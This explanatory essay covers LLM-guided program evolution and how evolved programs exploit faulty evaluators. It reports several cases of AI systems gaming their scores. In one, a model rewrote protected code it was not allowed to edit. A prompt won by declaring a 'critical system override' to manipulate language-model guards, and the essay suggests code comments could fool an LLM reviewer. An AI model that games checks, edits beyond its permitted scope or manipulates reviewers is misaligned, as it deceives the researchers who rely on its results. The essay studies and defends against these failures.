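Testing the construction on more primes could not show that it always works. The bound on random tests doesn't help either, because it is impossible to pick a prime at random with every prime equally likely. The researchers therefore used Deep Think, another Google AI system, to derive a formula for the size of the sets and a proof. They compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes, and AlphaProof then translated the proof into the language of Lean, a program that checks every step.

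This was possible because the proof, though long, was fairly elementary. AlphaEvolve also found constructions in four and five dimensions, but the four-dimensional proof was too hard for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes. The mathematicians checked the proofs for both dimensions by hand.

Scoring programs on many sizes reduces overfitting but doesn't eliminate it. When the researchers asked AlphaEvolve to reproduce a published construction of Nikodym sets, it slightly improved on the original with tricks that happened to work for small primes. They also found that programs generalised better when AlphaEvolve was given earlier solutions only for small sizes, perhaps because this steered the search toward a simple underlying idea.

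### Does Rice's theorem favour evolution?

Some people in online discussions of AI safety argue that nobody can prove an AI safe, so we should use evolution to breed safe ones, much as people bred dogs that aren't aggressive. They cite a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It applies to any property of what a program computes, such as "sorts every list correctly", that some programs have and others don't. No algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property.

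The theorem follows from the halting problem. Suppose a tester could always tell whether a program sorts correctly. To find out whether a program P ever stops, one could write a second program that runs P, ignores the result, and then sorts its input. The second program sorts correctly if and only if P stops, so the tester would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

This rules out a tester that works for all programs, but not a proof about a particular one. Merge sort has a proof of correctness, and so does the three-line program that returns the larger of two numbers. A designer can write programs in a form that makes proof easier and reject any program that the checker can't verify, though this will also reject some correct programs.

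Rice's theorem applies to evolution too, because it rules out a fitness function that always recognises safe programs. A real fitness function runs each program on a limited number of inputs, so evolution produces a program that was safe on those inputs but may be unsafe on others.

A more careful version of the argument concerns an AI that can rewrite itself. Such an AI might remove its own safeguard, so the designer would need a second safeguard to protect the first, then a third, and so on. One answer is to let the AI make only changes that it can prove will preserve both the safeguard and this rule. This would end the regress, but the AI would have to give up many useful changes that it couldn't prove safe. An evolved AI that rewrites itself has the same problem, because its tests covered only earlier versions of its code.

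The argument is right that nobody can yet prove a general AI safe, but the more basic reason is that nobody has precisely defined "safe". Writing a fitness function requires that definition as much as writing a proof does.

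## Programs that exploit errors in the scoring

A program can also get a high score for wrong results on the tested inputs if the evaluator contains an error or leaves out a condition. Such a program, like the sorting program that returned an empty list, is called a scoring exploit. Adding test cases usually doesn't remove an exploit, because the evaluator makes the same mistake on the new ones.

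A random mutation or a language model's mistake can produce a program that exploits a scoring error, even though the word "exploit" suggests intent. Selection then keeps the program because it scores well.

### Conditions that nobody checked

One task in Oved and colleagues' comparison was to order 300 database transactions so that they finish quickly. The highest-scoring program got 21,277, about five times the best result of independent sampling. It scheduled only three of the transactions, and the evaluator accepted the incomplete schedule. The best programs that scheduled all 300 scored about 4,400, barely more than independent sampling.

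*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem. While a language model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token, and for long prompts this cache can take up more memory than the model itself. The researchers used OpenEvolve to evolve policies that decide which entries to keep. In the final test, each policy had to discard 88% of the cache, and its score depended on how well the model then did on tasks about the text. Two of four runs returned policies that scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for the model with its whole cache.

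Both policies had kept the whole cache. The original code rearranged the positions so that the k most important ones came last, then returned the last k. The evolved versions skipped the second step and returned every position, and the evaluator never counted the positions returned. When the researchers restored the missing step, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, both below the best hand-designed method's 70.6.

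### Checks that cover only some points

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in their experiments with AlphaEvolve, which sometimes found loopholes in the setup instead of genuine solutions. One cause was that the evaluator tested some conditions only at separate points when they had to hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative.

For example, suppose an evaluator tests a function at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at all eleven points, but it equals −1 halfway between them. Halving the spacing would catch this function, but cos(40πx) would pass the finer test. A guarantee requires a limit on how fast the function can change. If its slope is never steeper than L and the points are h apart, every x is within h/2 of a tested point, so

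f(x) ≥ (value at the nearest tested point) − L · h/2

An evaluator that requires a value of at least L · h/2 at every tested point therefore accepts only functions that are never negative. It also rejects some valid functions that come close to zero.

Numerical integration has the same weakness. In the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, the score measured how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, and mathematicians had proved that this score can't exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could suggest any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. In every attempt, AlphaEvolve eventually found a highly irregular function for which the estimate was badly wrong and the score impossibly high. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, which a computer can integrate exactly.

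### Faulty simulators and evaluators within reach

Lehman and colleagues collected older cases caused by errors in a simulator. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved programs to control the brakes that stop an aircraft as it lands on a carrier. Nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately. They applied so much force that its value was too large for the simulator to store and rolled over to zero. Zero force meant no strain on the aircraft or the pilot, so the programs received perfect scores.

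Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that swam in simulated water. The simulator calculated their motion in short time steps, using a simple method whose errors accumulated when body parts moved fast. Some creatures gained energy from these errors by twitching small body parts quickly, and swam at unrealistic speeds.

A candidate can also damage the evaluator's data. In one experiment, the evaluator compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in text files, and one candidate deleted the files. With the files missing, the evaluator gave every candidate a perfect score.

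Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, announced in February 2025, used language models and evolution to speed up programs for graphics chips. Outside users soon found that some of the reported speedups were false. The company acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check.

Poudel and colleagues found that candidates could also include changes to code that was supposed to be off-limits. In a later run of 1,500 rounds, comments in the program marked the part that the language model was allowed to edit, but OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't mention these markers and nothing in the system enforced them. In round 1,264, the model rewrote the protected selection function and again removed the step that limits the number of entries. The new program scored 95.6 and replaced a sound one from round 1,073 that had scored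 90.7, and the search did not keep the older program.

If the evaluator includes a language model, candidates may be able to influence its answers. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write programs that guess a hidden mathematical function. The programs could question a cheap language model that knew the function and had been told not to reveal it. When a program asked in a certain way whether the function was periodic, the model sometimes named the function. The best programs then specialised in getting such replies quickly. The researchers stopped this by allowing only "yes" or "no" answers, although the model still often answered incorrectly.

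### Why selection makes errors worse

Suppose a search produces 100,000 candidates. When scored correctly, their scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, so the best one scores about 144. If one candidate instead exploits a scoring error and gets 500, the average rises by only 0.004, but the best score rises from 144 to 500. The search returns the program with the best score, so it returns the one that exploits the error.

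A longer search increases this risk. The table assumes that each new candidate has a one in 100,000 chance of being such an exploit.

| Candidates | Best honest score | Chance of at least one exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 132 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 139 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 144 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 149 | over 99.99% |

Testing a thousand times as many candidates raises the best score achieved without an exploit by only 17 points, but it makes finding an otherwise unlikely exploit nearly certain. Running the winner again may not reveal the exploit, because an exploit usually gets the same score each time, whereas a program that scored high by luck will probably score lower the second time.

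In an evolutionary search, an exploit can also become a parent. Consider a population of 1,000 that selects parents by tournaments of two, and suppose that an exploit beats every other program and passes the trick on to its offspring. A tournament produces an honest parent only if both of its candidates are honest. After t generations, the expected share of exploits is therefore about

1 − (1 − 1/1000)^(2^t)

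This is 0.2% after one generation, 64% after ten and 98% after twelve. (The formula ignores the chance that the first exploit never enters a tournament, and the chance that variation breaks the trick.)

Oved and colleagues saw this kind of takeover in their transaction task. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates got the score it produced. Much of the search therefore went into programs that were useless for the task.

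### How often it happens

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and published 32 stories. The stories show that exploits occur in many kinds of systems, but not how often, because nobody counted the runs in which nothing went wrong.

Oved and colleagues' audit provides counts. For each task, they checked whether the best program from each of 120 runs had really done the job.

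| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Best programs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering database transactions | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 |
| Sending data between cloud regions | No data delivered | 2 of 113 |
| Sending data between cloud regions | A false price | 2 of 113 |
| Placing language models on servers | 2% of requests answered | 22 of 120 |
| Packing circles | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |
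| Heilbronn triangles | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |

(On the cloud task, seven of the best programs could not be run again.)

Even a low rate of exploits per run can be a serious problem for someone who makes many runs and keeps the best result. In the transaction task, 2.5% of runs ended in an exploit. At that rate, 40 independent runs have a 64% chance of producing at least one, which would probably score highest.

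These rates do not apply to other models. When Oved and colleagues repeated the transaction task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of the 118 best programs they checked left out a transaction. On the cloud task, three of Gemini's best programs reported false prices. The counts are minimums, because an audit can find only the kinds of exploit it is designed to detect.

### Rejecting invalid output

After the failures with the cache, Poudel and colleagues changed the evaluator to check the output before scoring it. A policy that selects individual tokens must return exactly the permitted number of positions, with no repeats and none outside the prompt. The evaluator classifies any other output as invalid, however well the language model performs with it. The check takes little compute and prevents programs that use the exploit from becoming parents.

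The audit suggests that such checks work. The evaluators for circle packing and the Heilbronn problem already checked whether each solution was valid, and none of the 240 best programs on those tasks was an exploit. The evaluator can still give invalid programs partial credit, as Cheng and colleagues advise, as long as they all score below every valid program.

Checking the output doesn't help with a condition that nobody has thought of, and fixing one error in the scoring may lead the search to exploit another. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which the researcher Krcah evolved virtual creatures to jump. Krcah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that didn't move. Krcah then changed the score to how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures now evolved a heavy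 head on top of a long pole. They fell over head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air, and scored almost ten times as high as before without jumping.

Output checks don't correct a faulty simulator either. A command to brake extremely hard may be a legal output, and the error arises only when the simulator calculates the force.

The system has to restrict what candidates can reach to protect the evaluator. The candidate could not have deleted the answer files if they had been read-only. If OpenEvolve had rejected edits outside the marked region, the model could not have rewritten the selection function in round 1,264. But restricting access would not have prevented the first two cache failures, because the missing step was in code that the model was allowed to change.

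### Checking the winners again

A second check can be slower and stricter than the first because it has to examine only a few programs. Oved and colleagues went through each run's candidates in order and reran a program only if its recorded score would beat the best score that had passed the check so far. This required about six reruns per run instead of 200. On the transaction task, the second check reduced one system's apparent advantage over independent sampling from 406% to 2%.

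The second check has to be independent of whatever misled the first. In the cloud task, the simulator calculated a plan's cost from prices the candidate had submitted, so a plan with false prices appeared just as cheap when rerun. Only a comparison with the original network revealed the false prices. One such plan had been EvoX's best result, and removing it lowered that system's lead from 8% to 5%.

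Georgiev and colleagues used two evaluators on the uncertainty inequality, a problem that depends on where a function last changes sign. The fast one used ordinary computer arithmetic, whose rounding errors a candidate could exploit, and the slower one used exact fractions. For another problem, they tested a polynomial's values at a limited number of points during the search and at more points afterwards. A search can use a fast check for most candidates and a strict one for any candidate that takes the lead.

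A strict check run only at the end can't recover the effort the search has already wasted. Oved and colleagues had to exclude three transaction runs because all the top programs in those runs' archives were exploits. They recommend recording, during the search, how much of the task each candidate completes. A second check also misses any condition its author overlooked and any fault in a simulator that both checks use.

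### A second model as a reviewer

In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) added a language model that reads each candidate's code after scoring and judges whether the program solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs that it flags can't become parents.

They tested this on packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. When the stronger of two models wrote the programs, the reviewer flagged 7.8% of candidates in one setup and 16.6% in another. Without review, the same model produced programs with scores above 10¹⁰, although the best known packing scores about 2.636. The reviewer flagged none of the weaker model's programs. That model wrote far fewer candidates, but at a rate of 7.8% we would still expect about eight exploits per run.

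Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. This may well be true, but their evidence comes from two models on one task, with two runs per setup. They also did not measure how many exploits the reviewer missed or how many legitimate programs it flagged.

Review didn't lead to better packings. The stronger model's best valid score without review was 2.63599 in both setups. With review, it was 2.63599 in one setup and 2.63110 in the other. The weaker model did worse with review, probably because the reviewer used part of the token budget and had nothing to catch. These runs found good packings even though some of their candidates were exploits, unlike the transaction runs that an exploit took over.

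Simple arithmetic can also catch a score of 10¹⁰. The areas of the circles add up to at most 1, the area of the square, which limits the sum of the radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. The researchers discarded without review all scores above 3. But a program that let its circles overlap slightly could score 2.64 and pass this test, so the evaluator still has to check for overlaps.

Oved and colleagues found no exploits on the same packing problem, using a different model and evaluator. In Ishibashi and colleagues' system, the coding agents also worked in a folder that contained the evaluation code. Whether a task is vulnerable therefore depends on the experimenter's setup as well as the problem.

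A reviewer can notice that a program deletes files or leaves out a step, even if no rule forbids it. The reviewer is less likely to notice that a program exploits a rounding error or a fault in a simulator, because the code may look like a legitimate attempt at the task.

Candidates may also influence the reviewer. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a logic puzzle in which cheap language models played guards who answered questions about hidden prizes. AlphaEvolve quickly found a perfect strategy, but it won only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood complicated questions. After many rewordings, it found a prompt that won the full $110 every time by declaring a "critical system override" and ordering the guard to tell the truth. A program's comments could contain similar instructions to a reviewer, and if passing the review helps a program become a parent, selection will favour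 comments that get programs past the reviewer.

### Revising the evaluator against real outcomes

Testing a battery-charging program on a physical battery takes about four days, so a search for such programs has to rely largely on a proxy and may find candidates that the proxy overrates. *Janus* demonstrates this with a proxy for the brightness of a fluorescent protein, fitted to variants close to the natural form. As the search moved further from that form, the predicted score rose to about 5.6, while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

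Janus refits its proxies to real outcomes and gives less weight to those that scored bad candidates highly. A high predicted score moves a candidate up the queue for the real test, which it must pass to become a parent. Janus occasionally tests candidates without using the proxies, in case all of them underrate a good program.

On five engineering tasks, Janus was compared with a search that tested every candidate with the real evaluator. Janus needed 59% fewer real tests on average to reach 99% of that search's final improvement. The reduction ranged from 17% to 83%, with three runs per task. When Janus stopped evolving its proxies, the final improvement was 13% smaller on one task and 34% smaller on another.

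This method corrects a proxy that has stopped matching the real test, but not errors in the real test. If the real test leaves out a condition, the refitted proxies will leave it out too. In all five tasks, the "real" evaluator was a simulator. A candidate that exploited a fault in that simulator could therefore become a parent, and Janus would refit its proxies to favour similar candidates.
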